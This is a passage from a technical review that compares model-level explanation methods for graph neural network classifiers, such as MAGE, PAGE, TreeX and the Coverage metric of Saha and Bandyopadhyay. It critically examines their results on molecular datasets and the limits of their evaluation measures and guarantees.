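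A generator then learns from molecules that the classifier assigns to the class. It produces a tree of motifs, then joins neighbouring motifs into a molecule. At each join, it discards chemically impossible combinations and ranks the rest by the classifier's output.

Yu and Gao compared MAGE with the two older generators on six molecular datasets. The table gives their results on Mutagenicity, the dataset of 4,337 molecules. (They number the classes, and their study of settings identifies class 0 as Mutagen.)

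| Method | Valid molecules, Mutagen | Valid molecules, Nonmutagen | Mean probability, Mutagen | Mean probability, Nonmutagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 34% | 25% | 0.899 | 0.983 |
| GNNInterpreter | 11% | 21% | 0.854 | 0.994 |
| MAGE | 100% | 100% | 0.998 | 0.994 |

The results for the older methods show how confidently a classifier scores impossible molecules. Only 21% of GNNInterpreter's Nonmutagen graphs were valid, yet the average probability was 0.994. If both figures come from the same graphs, the invalid ones must have averaged at least 0.99, even if every valid graph got a probability of 1. Some invalid graphs may have failed the check only because of their bond types, but a graph clearly did not have to be a possible molecule for the classifier to be confident.

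MAGE achieves perfect validity because it discards every impossible combination. The small gain in probability is harder to interpret, because Yu and Gao tried four thresholds for admitting motifs to the Mutagen vocabulary, and the 0.998 comes from the one with the highest average probability. That vocabulary still contains 1,206 motifs, so a reader who sees only a few of the resulting molecules will struggle to tell which of their parts matter.

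They also checked whether any explanation graph was a copy of a training molecule, and found no copies on any dataset. They take this as evidence that the graphs reflect what the classifier has learned, but a molecule generator that never used the classifier could pass the same test.

Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026) say that generators with such constraints, including D4Explainer, MAGE and their own Graphon-Explainer, still produce graphs that score highly but do not resemble the data. They tested only XGNN and GNNInterpreter, so they have not shown this for the newer methods.

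### Selecting patterns instead of generating them

PAGE (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2022) clusters the embeddings of a class's real graphs. It then searches the graphs near each cluster's centre for a shared subgraph, which it uses as a prototype of the class.

GLGExplainer, from the same year, starts from instance-level explanations, which are fragments that another method has extracted from many graphs. It groups these fragments, then learns a logical formula over the groups to approximate the classifier's predictions. A formula might be "Mutagen if a fragment from group 1 is present and none from group 2".

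According to Saha and Bandyopadhyay, the developers of both methods argue that generative explainers are inherently prone to producing meaningless graphs with high scores. The argument predates D4Explainer and MAGE, and was reasonable given XGNN and GNNInterpreter. "Inherently" seems too strong now that a generator can guarantee valid molecules. But developers still have to choose a constraint that keeps each generator's graphs near the data, whereas a subgraph taken from the dataset is already part of it.

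Saha and Bandyopadhyay ran PAGE on MUTAG and generated ten explanations per class. The average class probability was 0.992 for Mutagen and 0.926 for Nonmutagen, while GNNInterpreter's averages on the same classifier were 0.987 and 1.000. PAGE's 0.926 is slightly below the 0.932 that Wang and Shen's classifier gave to random graphs. The comparison is loose because the classifiers are different networks, but it is a reason to compare selected patterns with a random baseline as well.

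Selection does not always lower confidence. On IMDB-Multi, a dataset of social networks with three classes, PAGE's subgraphs scored between 0.855 and 0.955 and GNNInterpreter's graphs between 0.650 and 0.754. Higher-scoring graphs existed, but GNNInterpreter's search did not find them. On Reddit threads, GNNInterpreter's graphs scored higher, and Saha and Bandyopadhyay suspect that PAGE's search for shared subgraphs fails on large graphs.

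A more basic difficulty is that part of a real graph is not a real graph. When the classifier scores a prototype on its own, the input is a fragment without its usual surroundings, as in deletion-based fidelity. Choosing patterns from the data ensures that they occur in real molecules, but only tests on whole molecules can show that the classifier uses them there.

GLGExplainer avoids this to some extent, because its formula makes predictions for whole graphs. But it depends on the method that supplies the fragments, and rival teams report poor results for it. Its formula agreed with the classifier on 39% of test molecules in Mutagenicity and 10% in NCI1, another two-class molecular dataset. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from the paper on LogicXGNN, a competing method. They are suspiciously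 low. With two classes, a formula that predicted the wrong class for 90% of molecules would be right for 90% if its predictions were reversed. More probably, the formulas produced no clear prediction for most molecules and the evaluation counted those cases as disagreements.

### Rules that reconstruct the logits

Lu, Mills and colleagues designed their own method, TreeX, to reproduce the classifier's logits as well as its predicted class. It leaves the message-passing and final layers unchanged and replaces the readout between them.

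TreeX first clusters the node vectors of the training graphs into concepts and illustrates each one with a typical real subgraph. It then learns logical rules about which concepts are present or absent. Each rule $r$ gets a vector $e_r$, built from the vectors of its concepts, and the reconstructed logits for a graph $G$ are

$$\hat o_G = \phi\Big(\sum_r w_r\,z_r(G)\,e_r\Big)$$

Here $z_r(G)$ is how strongly the graph satisfies the rule, $w_r$ is a learned weight, and $\phi$ is the classifier's own final layers. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat o_G$ as close as possible to the original logits.

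Rules suit default classes better than drawings do, because a rule can refer to the absence of a concept. When Lu, Mills and colleagues removed negation from the rules for Mutagenicity, the average error in the logits rose from 1.23 to 6.68. The error in the probabilities did not rise, which is another case where large differences in the logits are not visible after softmax.

On test molecules from Mutagenicity, the full method's probabilities differed from the classifier's by 0.21 on average, and the two agreed on the predicted class for 80% of molecules. This agreement rate is the faithfulness $F_D(R)$ defined in the previous section, with the test molecules as $D$. A generated graph has no such score until someone turns it into a rule. The rules are still an incomplete explanation, since they mispredict the classifier's output for one molecule in five. On BA-2Motifs, the synthetic dataset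 of houses and rings, the average difference in probability was only 0.03.

Lu, Mills and colleagues also remove the most important rules one at a time and find that the logit of the predicted class falls. They conclude that the rules are functional units. But they remove the rules from the reconstruction, not from the original classifier, which contains no such rules. The test therefore shows how TreeX reaches its answer, while the classifier may reach the same answer in a different way.

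High agreement on real molecules also would not extend to strange ones. TreeX assigns the pieces of a new graph to concepts it fixed during training, so it would presumably assign an oxygen with six neighbours to the nearest concept.

### Where the realism comes from

A realistic explanation graph may owe its appearance to the data model and not to the classifier. Suppose a generator draws graphs with a probability $q$ proportional to $p(G)\,P(c \mid G)$, where $p(G)$ comes from the data model and $P(c \mid G)$ from the classifier. D4Explainer's sampling formula multiplies the two in this way at each step. For any two graphs,

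$$\frac{q(G_1)}{q(G_2)} = \frac{p(G_1)}{p(G_2)}\cdot\frac{P(c \mid G_1)}{P(c \mid G_2)}$$

If the classifier gives both graphs a probability of at least 0.9, the last factor lies between 0.9 and 1.11. The data model's factor can easily be a million. So among the graphs that the classifier confidently accepts, the data model decides almost entirely which ones the user sees. (D4Explainer in fact picks the best of $K$ candidates, which gives the classifier more influence than the formula implies, but it can pick only from what the denoiser proposes.)

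Explanations from these methods are easy to misread on MUTAG. Every compound in the dataset has a nitro group and a ring, so any good model of the data will generate graphs with both, whichever class the user asks for and whatever the classifier has learned. Nitro groups in the Mutagen explanation would therefore reflect the dataset rather than the classifier.

Yu and Gao provide some evidence about this by switching off each of the two losses in MAGE's generator in turn. The reconstruction loss makes the generator imitate its training molecules, and the property loss ties it to the classifier. The table shows the average class probability on Mutagenicity with each loss alone and with both.

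| Loss used in training | Mutagen | Nonmutagen |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| Property only | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.998 | 0.994 |

A generator that only imitates molecules already gets a probability above 0.98, and the property loss adds at most 0.015. This would be unsurprising if the molecules it imitates already get high probabilities. The classifier still affects the first row, because it selects the motifs and the training molecules and ranks the combinations during decoding. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the structure would remain without the classifier.

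Lu and colleagues warn in *GNNAnatomy* that users must also trust the explaining network. This concern applies more strongly to these methods than to GNNInterpreter, because a learned data model has many more parameters than a table of edge probabilities. Saha and Bandyopadhyay present Graphon-Explainer as needing no additional black box, which is a fair point in its favour, although a graphon can also impose the structure of the data on an explanation.

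### What a confined search cannot find

These methods can miss what a classifier actually measures. For the imaginary classifier that measures only the share of oxygen atoms, an unconstrained search returns a graph made entirely of oxygen. A method that assembles real parts might instead return trinitrobenzene, a carbon ring with three nitro groups. Its Mutagen probability is 0.998 because six of its 15 atoms are oxygen. But it is also a real substance, so a chemist would naturally conclude that the classifier recognises nitro groups on a ring.

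That conclusion is wrong, since the ring and the nitrogens contribute only to the atom count. This is obvious from the absurd graph but not from the sensible one. In a dataset where every compound has a nitro group, the number of oxygens rises and falls with the number of nitro groups, so methods that stay close to the data will have trouble separating the two. A carboxyl group or a chain of oxygens would separate them, but the carboxyl group may not be in the vocabulary and the chain certainly is not.

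The Motif dataset provides a less artificial case. Yue and colleagues count GIN-Graph's correct drawing of House-X as a success, but it would not have prompted anyone to build the false motifs that fooled Wang and Shen's classifier. (The classifier that Yue and colleagues explained may not share the flaw, but the correct drawing would not show that either.)

MAGE is less restrictive than PAGE, which can show only subgraphs that real graphs share. MAGE can combine familiar motifs in unfamiliar ways, so it could reveal that a classifier responds to an unusual number of nitro groups. Missing such responses matters most to someone who plans to use the classifier to rank newly designed molecules.

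### Explaining a classifier that has learned nothing about the classes

Researchers can test how much of an explanation comes from the classifier by running the same method on a classifier that has learned nothing about the classes, such as a network with its initial random weights or one trained on the same molecules with shuffled labels. Everything else, including the data model and its settings, stays the same.

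Shuffling the labels is probably better than using an untrained network, which may assign nearly every molecule to one class and leave MAGE with nothing to learn from for the other. A network trained on shuffled labels can memorise many of them and so make confident predictions in both classes, for reasons unrelated to mutagenicity. It should have the same architecture as the original network, and the experiment needs several shufflings because a single one could resemble the true labels by chance.

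The comparison should use many graphs and count particular features. In an invented example, 96% of the Mutagen graphs for the real classifier contain a nitro group and 70% contain fused rings, while the shares for the shuffled classifiers are 95% and 30%. In that case, the nitro groups come from the data model, and only the fused rings are evidence about what the real classifier learned. If the shuffled classifiers also give their explanation graphs probabilities near 0.99, a high probability does not distinguish the real classifier from the shuffled ones either.

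A generator trained only on molecules that the dataset labels as Mutagen will produce graphs that resemble mutagens even when the classifier is useless. To reveal this, the control must shuffle the labels only for the classifier and keep the original labels for the generator.

For a rule-based method such as TreeX, the test has to compare the rules themselves. It would be concerning if a classifier trained on shuffled labels yielded the same rules with the same weights as one trained on the true labels. High agreement between the rules and the shuffled-label classifier's logits would not be concerning, because a faithful method should reproduce a classifier's logits as well as it can, whatever labels the classifier was trained on.

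Neither *GIN-Graph* nor *MAGE* includes this control, and MAGE's run without the property loss is only a partial substitute. Removing the classifier's influence altogether would take less computation than retraining it. This means setting $\lambda$ to zero in GIN-Graph, provided the classifier has not been used for pruning, and setting $K$ to 1 in D4Explainer, so that there is only one candidate to choose from. The smallest $K$ in Chen and colleagues' main comparison of settings is 10. They also cut the number of steps from 100 to 10 with $K$ at 20, and the average class probability on the molecules fell from 0.832 to 0.524. The drop could mean that the classifier's repeated choices matter a great deal, but fewer steps also give the denoiser fewer chances to repair the graph.

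## Measuring explanation quality beyond class probability

A random graph can get as high a class probability as an optimised explanation graph, so researchers need another way to compare explanations. Yue and colleagues combine the probability with two measures of how closely a graph resembles the real graphs of its class. Saha and Bandyopadhyay evaluate explanation graphs as a set, measuring how many of the class's real graphs the set accounts for.

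### GIN-Graph's validation score

The validation score of Yue and colleagues is the cube root of three numbers multiplied together:

$$v = \sqrt[3]{s\,p\,d}, \qquad d = e^{-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}}$$

In this score, $s$ is the cosine similarity between the graph's embedding and the class average, and $p$ is the class probability. The degree score $d$ depends on $x$, the number of edges per node, and on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $x$ among the class's real graphs. It is 1 when $x = \mu$ and falls to 0.61 one standard deviation away. Because the overall score is a product, a very low value on any one measure makes it low, even if the others are high.

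The table shows the score each of four graphs would get with perfect similarity and probability, using the Nonmutagen values ($\mu$ = 1.12 and $\sigma$ = 0.044).

| Graph | Edges per node | Degree score | Highest possible validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of 10 atoms | 0.90 | 0.000004 | 0.016 |
| Nitrobenzene | 1.00 | 0.024 | 0.29 |
| 18 atoms joined at random by 20 edges | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
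| Nitro group alone | 0.67 | about 10⁻²³ | 0.00000002 |

The path scores close to 0, as it should, and so do the two Nonmutagen graphs that Yue and colleagues call invalid. The one they consider valid scores 0.63.

The randomly wired graph passes easily. With a similarity of 0.9 and a probability of 0.99, it would score 0.956, close to the averages for the ten best Nonmutagen graphs from GIN-Graph (0.971) and GNNInterpreter (0.957). A connected graph with $n$ nodes and $r$ independent cycles has $1 + (r-1)/n$ edges per node, so the degree score measures only whether such a graph has about the right number of cycles for its size.

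The nitro group fails because three atoms in a row have too few edges to resemble a whole molecule. Yet Yue and colleagues cite the nitro group as a good "local" explanation, one that shows a fine detail of what the classifier has learned. Any explanation without a cycle has the same problem. The validation score can rule out some absurd graphs, but implausible molecules can still score high and good explanations can score low.

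### Sufficiency risk

Saha and Bandyopadhyay evaluate a set of explanation graphs, ten per class in their experiments on real data. They suppose that the classifier associates each real graph with some of the explanation graphs, and call this association its membership, $M(G)$. If the set captures the classifier's reasoning, the membership of a graph should be enough to predict its class probability. Sufficiency risk is the average squared error of the best such prediction:

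$$SR_c = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f_c(G) - \mathbb{E}[f_c(G) \mid M(G)]\big)^2 \,\Big|\, G \in \hat{\mathcal G}_c\Big]$$

The average runs over $\hat{\mathcal G}_c$, the graphs that the classifier assigns to class $c$. Suppose there are four. Two belong to the first explanation graph and have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, and two belong to the second and have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60. The best predictions are the group averages, 0.90 and 0.65. Every prediction is off by 0.05, so the risk is 0.0025. Without the memberships, the best prediction for all four would be 0.775, with a mean squared error of 0.018.

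Nobody can observe which explanation graphs, if any, the classifier associates with a molecule, so Saha and Bandyopadhyay assign membership by distance instead. Each real graph belongs to the explanation graph with the nearest embedding if the distance $D(G)$ is at most some radius $r$, and otherwise to none.

### Coverage and the radius

Coverage is the share of the class's graphs that lie within the radius of at least one explanation graph:

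$$\text{Cov}_c(r) = \Pr\big(D(G) \le r \mid G \in \hat{\mathcal G}_c\big)$$

To connect it with sufficiency risk, Saha and Bandyopadhyay use the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the classifier's final part. This is a limit on how fast the class probability can change, so two embeddings a distance $D$ apart have probabilities that differ by at most $LD$. They prove that

$$SR_c \le L^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(G)^2\,\mathbf 1\{D(G)\le r\}\big] + \tfrac14\big(1-\text{Cov}_c(r)\big)$$

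where both terms again concern only graphs in $\hat{\mathcal G}_c$. A graph within the radius adds at most $L^2D^2$ to the average. Outside the radius, the proof relies only on the fact that a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

Covering a graph adds less to the bound than leaving it out as long as $L^2D^2$ is below 1/4, so the bound is lowest at radius $r^* = 1/(2L)$, whatever the distances are.

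In a small example, $L = 1$, so the radius is 0.5. The explanation graphs have embeddings $M_1 = (0, 0)$, $M_2 = (0.3, 0)$ and $M_3 = (2, 0.3)$.

| Real graph's embedding | Distance to $M_1$ | Distance to $M_2$ | Distance to $M_3$ | Within 0.5 of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 2.00 | $M_1$, $M_2$ |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.71 | $M_1$, $M_2$ |
| (−0.4, 0) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 2.42 | $M_1$ |
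| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 1.70 | 0.30 | $M_3$ |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.22 | none |

Four of the five graphs lie within the radius of an explanation graph, so Coverage is 0.8. Their squared distances to the nearest explanation graph are 0.09, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09. The sum of these distances, divided by five, adds 0.07 to the bound on the risk. The uncovered graph adds 0.05, so the bound is 0.12.

In their experiments, Saha and Bandyopadhyay measure the angle between embeddings instead of the distance, because rescaling the embeddings can otherwise push Coverage to 0 or 1. The best radius then becomes

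$$r^*_\theta = 2\arcsin\!\big(\min\{1, \tfrac{1}{4L}\}\big)$$

With $L = 1$ this is 29 degrees, and with $L = 0.5$ it is 60 degrees, so the value of $L$ matters a lot. They describe calculating $L$ from the spectral norm of the final linear layer, which is the most that the layer can stretch a vector. But the class probability also passes through softmax, and *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax at least halves distances. If they left softmax out, their $L$ is at least twice as large as necessary and their Coverage values may be too low.

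### Greedy Gain Area and Overlap

Two explanation sets with the same Coverage can differ in how much each graph contributes. The Greedy Gain Area (GGA) measures how quickly Coverage builds up. To compute it, one repeatedly adds the explanation graph that covers the most new real graphs, records the total Coverage after each addition, and averages these totals. In the example, adding $M_1$ first gives a Coverage of 0.6, $M_3$ raises it to 0.8, and $M_2$ adds nothing. The GGA is the average of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, or about 0.73. A GGA close to the final Coverage means that the first few explanation graphs account for nearly all of it.

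Overlap measures redundancy. It adds up the number of real graphs that each explanation graph covers, subtracts the number of distinct real graphs covered, and divides the result by that same number. In the example this is (3 + 2 + 1 − 4)/4 = 0.5. With ten explanation graphs, the maximum Overlap is 9, when all ten cover exactly the same real graphs.

Saha and Bandyopadhyay tested the measures on MixedShapes, a synthetic dataset in which graphs in one class contain either stars or lollipops, and graphs in the other contain either grids or trees. Explanation sets with only one of a class's two motifs got about the same class probability as sets with both, but their Coverage was much lower and their Overlap was higher. The measures can therefore detect when an explanation set has missed one of the motifs in a class, which the class probability did not show.

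### Results on MUTAG

The comparison on real data includes XGNN, GNNInterpreter and PAGE.

| Class | Method | Coverage | GGA | Overlap | Mean class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | XGNN | 0.773 ± 0.117 | 0.710 | 7.3 | 0.966 |
| Mutagenic | GNNInterpreter | 0.411 ± 0.117 | 0.344 | 6.6 | 0.987 |
| Mutagenic | PAGE | 0.778 ± 0.117 | 0.721 | 5.6 | 0.992 |
| Nonmutagenic | XGNN | 0.885 ± 0.185 | 0.829 | 8.4 | 1.000 |
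| Nonmutagenic | GNNInterpreter | 0.599 ± 0.185 | 0.514 | 4.7 | 1.000 |
| Nonmutagenic | PAGE | 0.823 ± 0.185 | 0.639 | 7.7 | 0.926 |

For the mutagenic class, GNNInterpreter's graphs have a higher class probability than XGNN's but only about half the Coverage. Saha and Bandyopadhyay attribute the lower Coverage to GNNInterpreter's disconnected and chemically invalid graphs, which XGNN's valency rule and PAGE's use of connected subgraphs help to avoid. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by running XGNN without its valency rule.

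The low figure is a little surprising, given the similarity term in Wang and Shen's objective. But a graph can point in nearly the same direction as the class average and still be far from most members of the class. Also, a cosine similarity of 0.9 is an angle of 26 degrees, and if $L$ were 2, the radius would be only 14 degrees.

The confidence intervals separate GNNInterpreter from the other two methods for the mutagenic class, but not for the nonmutagenic class. There, GNNInterpreter's interval runs from 0.414 to 0.784, overlapping XGNN's, which starts at 0.700, and PAGE's, which starts at 0.638. By Saha and Bandyopadhyay's own criterion, the nonmutagenic data cannot establish a difference. A paired comparison might, since all three methods are tested on the same molecules and we could count the molecules that one method covers and another misses.

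The intervals use the formula $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with $\delta = 0.05$, so their widths give the number of graphs, $n$. The widths correspond to about 134 mutagenic and 54 nonmutagenic predictions, which add up to the 188 compounds in MUTAG. The calculation apparently includes the compounds used to train the classifier, but the formula assumes a sample independent of the training data.

The intervals also don't account for variation between runs of a generator. Another ten graphs from GNNInterpreter might have a different Coverage. For instance-level explanations, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) proposes a consistency measure that compares two explanations of the same graph by the same method. Running each model-level generator several times and reporting the range of Coverage would serve a similar purpose.

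Overlap is high for every method. XGNN's Overlap of 7.3 means that a covered molecule lies within the radius of, on average, 8.3 of the ten graphs, so most of the ten are interchangeable by this measure.

### Results on other datasets

On the Reddit threads, GNNInterpreter had higher Coverage than PAGE for both classes, 0.864 against 0.799 and 0.772 against 0.575. The intervals overlap for the first pair but not for the second.

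XGNN produced only single nodes and lines on Reddit and IMDB-Multi, and its Coverage was zero for every class. The classifier still gave these trivial graphs probabilities of 0.50 to 0.54 on IMDB-Multi, well above the 0.33 of an even guess among three classes. GNNInterpreter and PAGE both covered more than 90% of each IMDB-Multi class. For several classes Overlap was 9.0, so a single explanation graph would have covered as much as all ten. Saha and Bandyopadhyay conclude that a few motifs are enough to explain these classes. Alternatively, the classifier may place the class's graphs so close together that almost any dense graph would cover them. Measuring the Coverage of random graphs of typical density would help to decide between these two interpretations.

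On OGB-MOLHIV, a dataset of 41,127 molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV, GNNInterpreter's graphs for the rare class of inhibitors covered 81% of the molecules that the classifier assigned to that class, but their average class probability was only 0.449. The classifier would assign a graph with that probability to the other class. This can happen because the radius $r^*$ is large enough for an explanation graph and a real graph it covers to differ in class probability by as much as 0.5.

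Saha and Bandyopadhyay suspect that the classifier memorised particular inhibitors instead of learning a pattern. They deleted random atoms from 50 molecules assigned to the rare class. Deleting one atom changed the label for 67% of them, and deleting three changed it for 94%. The predictions are fragile, but memorisation may not be the reason. Deleting an atom can split a molecule in two, and a classifier that defaults to the common class might relabel such fragments even if it had memorised nothing.

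### How much the certificate rules out

Saha and Bandyopadhyay call their bound a certificate because it limits the sufficiency risk without assumptions about the distribution of the data. They don't compare it with what one would know without any explanation. The calculations and counterexamples below, which are not theirs, suggest that the certificate guarantees much less than its name implies.

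In a two-class task, every graph assigned to a class has a probability of at least 0.5 for that class. A variable that stays between 0.5 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/16, or 0.0625, so the sufficiency risk cannot exceed this value even if the explanation set is empty. The certificate is informative only if it is below 1/16. Its second term alone exceeds 1/16 whenever Coverage is below 0.75.

For GNNInterpreter's mutagenic graphs, this term is 0.147, so the certificate adds nothing. For XGNN and PAGE it is about 0.057 and 0.056. That leaves very little room for the first term, which the published results do not include. The certificate would improve on 1/16 only if the covered molecules typically lay within a fifth of the radius from their nearest explanation graph. The small example above has a Coverage of 0.8 and still fails, with a bound of 0.12. (With three classes, an assigned graph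 has a probability of at least 1/3, the limit without explanations is 1/9, and Coverage has to exceed 0.56.)

Coverage on its own guarantees nothing at the recommended radius. Saha and Bandyopadhyay also state a simpler bound that replaces every distance within the radius by the radius itself:

$$SR_c \le L^2r^2\,\text{Cov}_c(r) + \tfrac14\big(1-\text{Cov}_c(r)\big)$$

At $r = 1/(2L)$, the factor $L^2r^2$ is 1/4, so the right-hand side is 1/4 for every value of Coverage. Any guarantee must therefore depend on how far inside the radius the graphs lie.

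A more basic difficulty is that sufficiency risk is low for any explanation when the classifier is confident. If all the graphs assigned to a class have probabilities between 0.9 and 1, the risk is at most 0.0025. In the house and ring example, every graph with a ring gets a probability of 0.98 for Cycle, so the risk is zero for any explanation set, even one made entirely of houses. An explanation should show why the classifier assigned graphs to a class, but sufficiency risk concerns differences in probability among the graphs already assigned to it.

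The step from the distance-based membership to the true one is also doubtful. Saha and Bandyopadhyay prove that the true risk is no higher than the risk with a substitute if the substitute contains no information about the probability that the true membership lacks. They argue that distances meet this condition because distances depend only on the embedding. But the embedding determines the probability completely, so distances can carry such information. Suppose the classifier relies on the same motif in every graph, and gives half of them a probability of 0.6 and the other half 1.0. Knowing the motif leaves a risk of 0.04. If the explanation graph's radius happens to include only the second half, the distance-based membership separates the two halves and has a risk of zero. In that case, a low risk with the substitute does not guarantee a low true risk.

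The angular version has another gap because its proof scales every embedding to length 1 before applying the classifier's last layer, while the real classifier uses embeddings of any length. With a sum readout, the embeddings of two and ten copies of nitrobenzene point in the same direction, but the classifier in the earlier example gave these graphs Mutagen probabilities of 0.51 and 0.9997. If a class consisted of these two graphs in equal numbers, one explanation graph whose embedding points in that direction would have a Coverage of 1 and a certified risk of 0. The actual risk would be 0.06, close to the highest possible value.

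Angles do not fully remove the dependence on scale either. Doubling every embedding and halving the last layer's weights changes no predictions. The angles also stay the same, but $L$ halves, so the angular radius grows and Coverage can rise. Coverage computed with ordinary distances would not change, because the distances and the radius both double.

Saha and Bandyopadhyay also suggest stopping once further explanation graphs barely increase Coverage. They say those graphs can barely reduce the sufficiency risk, but this is not always true. If one explanation graph covers all of the same two halves, with probabilities of 0.6 and 1.0, a second graph closer to the confident half adds no Coverage. It still separates the two halves and lowers the risk from 0.04 to zero.

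These objections apply to the guarantee, but coverage can still be a useful description of which real graphs resemble an explanation in the classifier's embedding. The MixedShapes experiment shows that coverage can detect a real fault.

### Relying on the classifier's own embedding

Using the classifier's embedding takes account of what the network has learned and needs no annotated answer. But Coverage, like GNNInterpreter's similarity term, cannot detect any difference that the classifier ignores. That is reasonable for a measure of faithfulness, but it means that high Coverage cannot show that an explanation graph is realistic. Saha and Bandyopadhyay found that explanation sets with higher Coverage were closer to the class by Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions. If they calculated that distance from the same embeddings, as seems likely, it misses the same differences.

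Conversely, a correct motif can score badly because its embedding differs from those of whole graphs. When Yue and colleagues removed the motifs from graphs in the Motif dataset, accuracy for the four motif classes fell from at least 99% to at most 0.17%, so the classifier clearly relied on them. Yet in a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, the bare motifs lay far from all the clusters of real graphs. Such projections can distort distances, but a bare motif could well have low Coverage here despite being the right explanation. This need not always happen, since bare motifs had higher Coverage than plain backbones on 4Shapes.

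The easiest way to get high Coverage is to choose typical members of the class. Saha and Bandyopadhyay explicitly allow real graphs as explanations. Ten well-chosen mutagens from the dataset would probably have high class probabilities, high Coverage and little Overlap, but a reader would still have to work out which of their features mattered. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in networks that produce their own explanations. These networks can predict labels as well as possible while their explanations have nothing to do with how they infer the labels.

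Rule-based explanations allow a more direct measure of coverage. *LogicXGNN* (2025) removes all chemically invalid patterns from an explanation and then measures the share of the class's graphs for which the remaining rule still gives the correct prediction. This requires no radius, and a reader can check the rule on any molecule. But a rule that is true of every graph would also cover the class perfectly, so the rule needs to be tested on the other class too.

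Saha and Bandyopadhyay's Coverage needs the same check. A set that covers 78% of the mutagens is weak evidence of what distinguishes them if it also covers 75% of the nonmutagens. This could happen on MUTAG, where Lv and Chen's carbon ring with a nitro group occurred in most compounds of both classes. Reporting Coverage for both classes and for random graphs would require only a few more distance calculations. A set that covers only one class would still need the insertion test to show that its patterns change the classifier's predictions.
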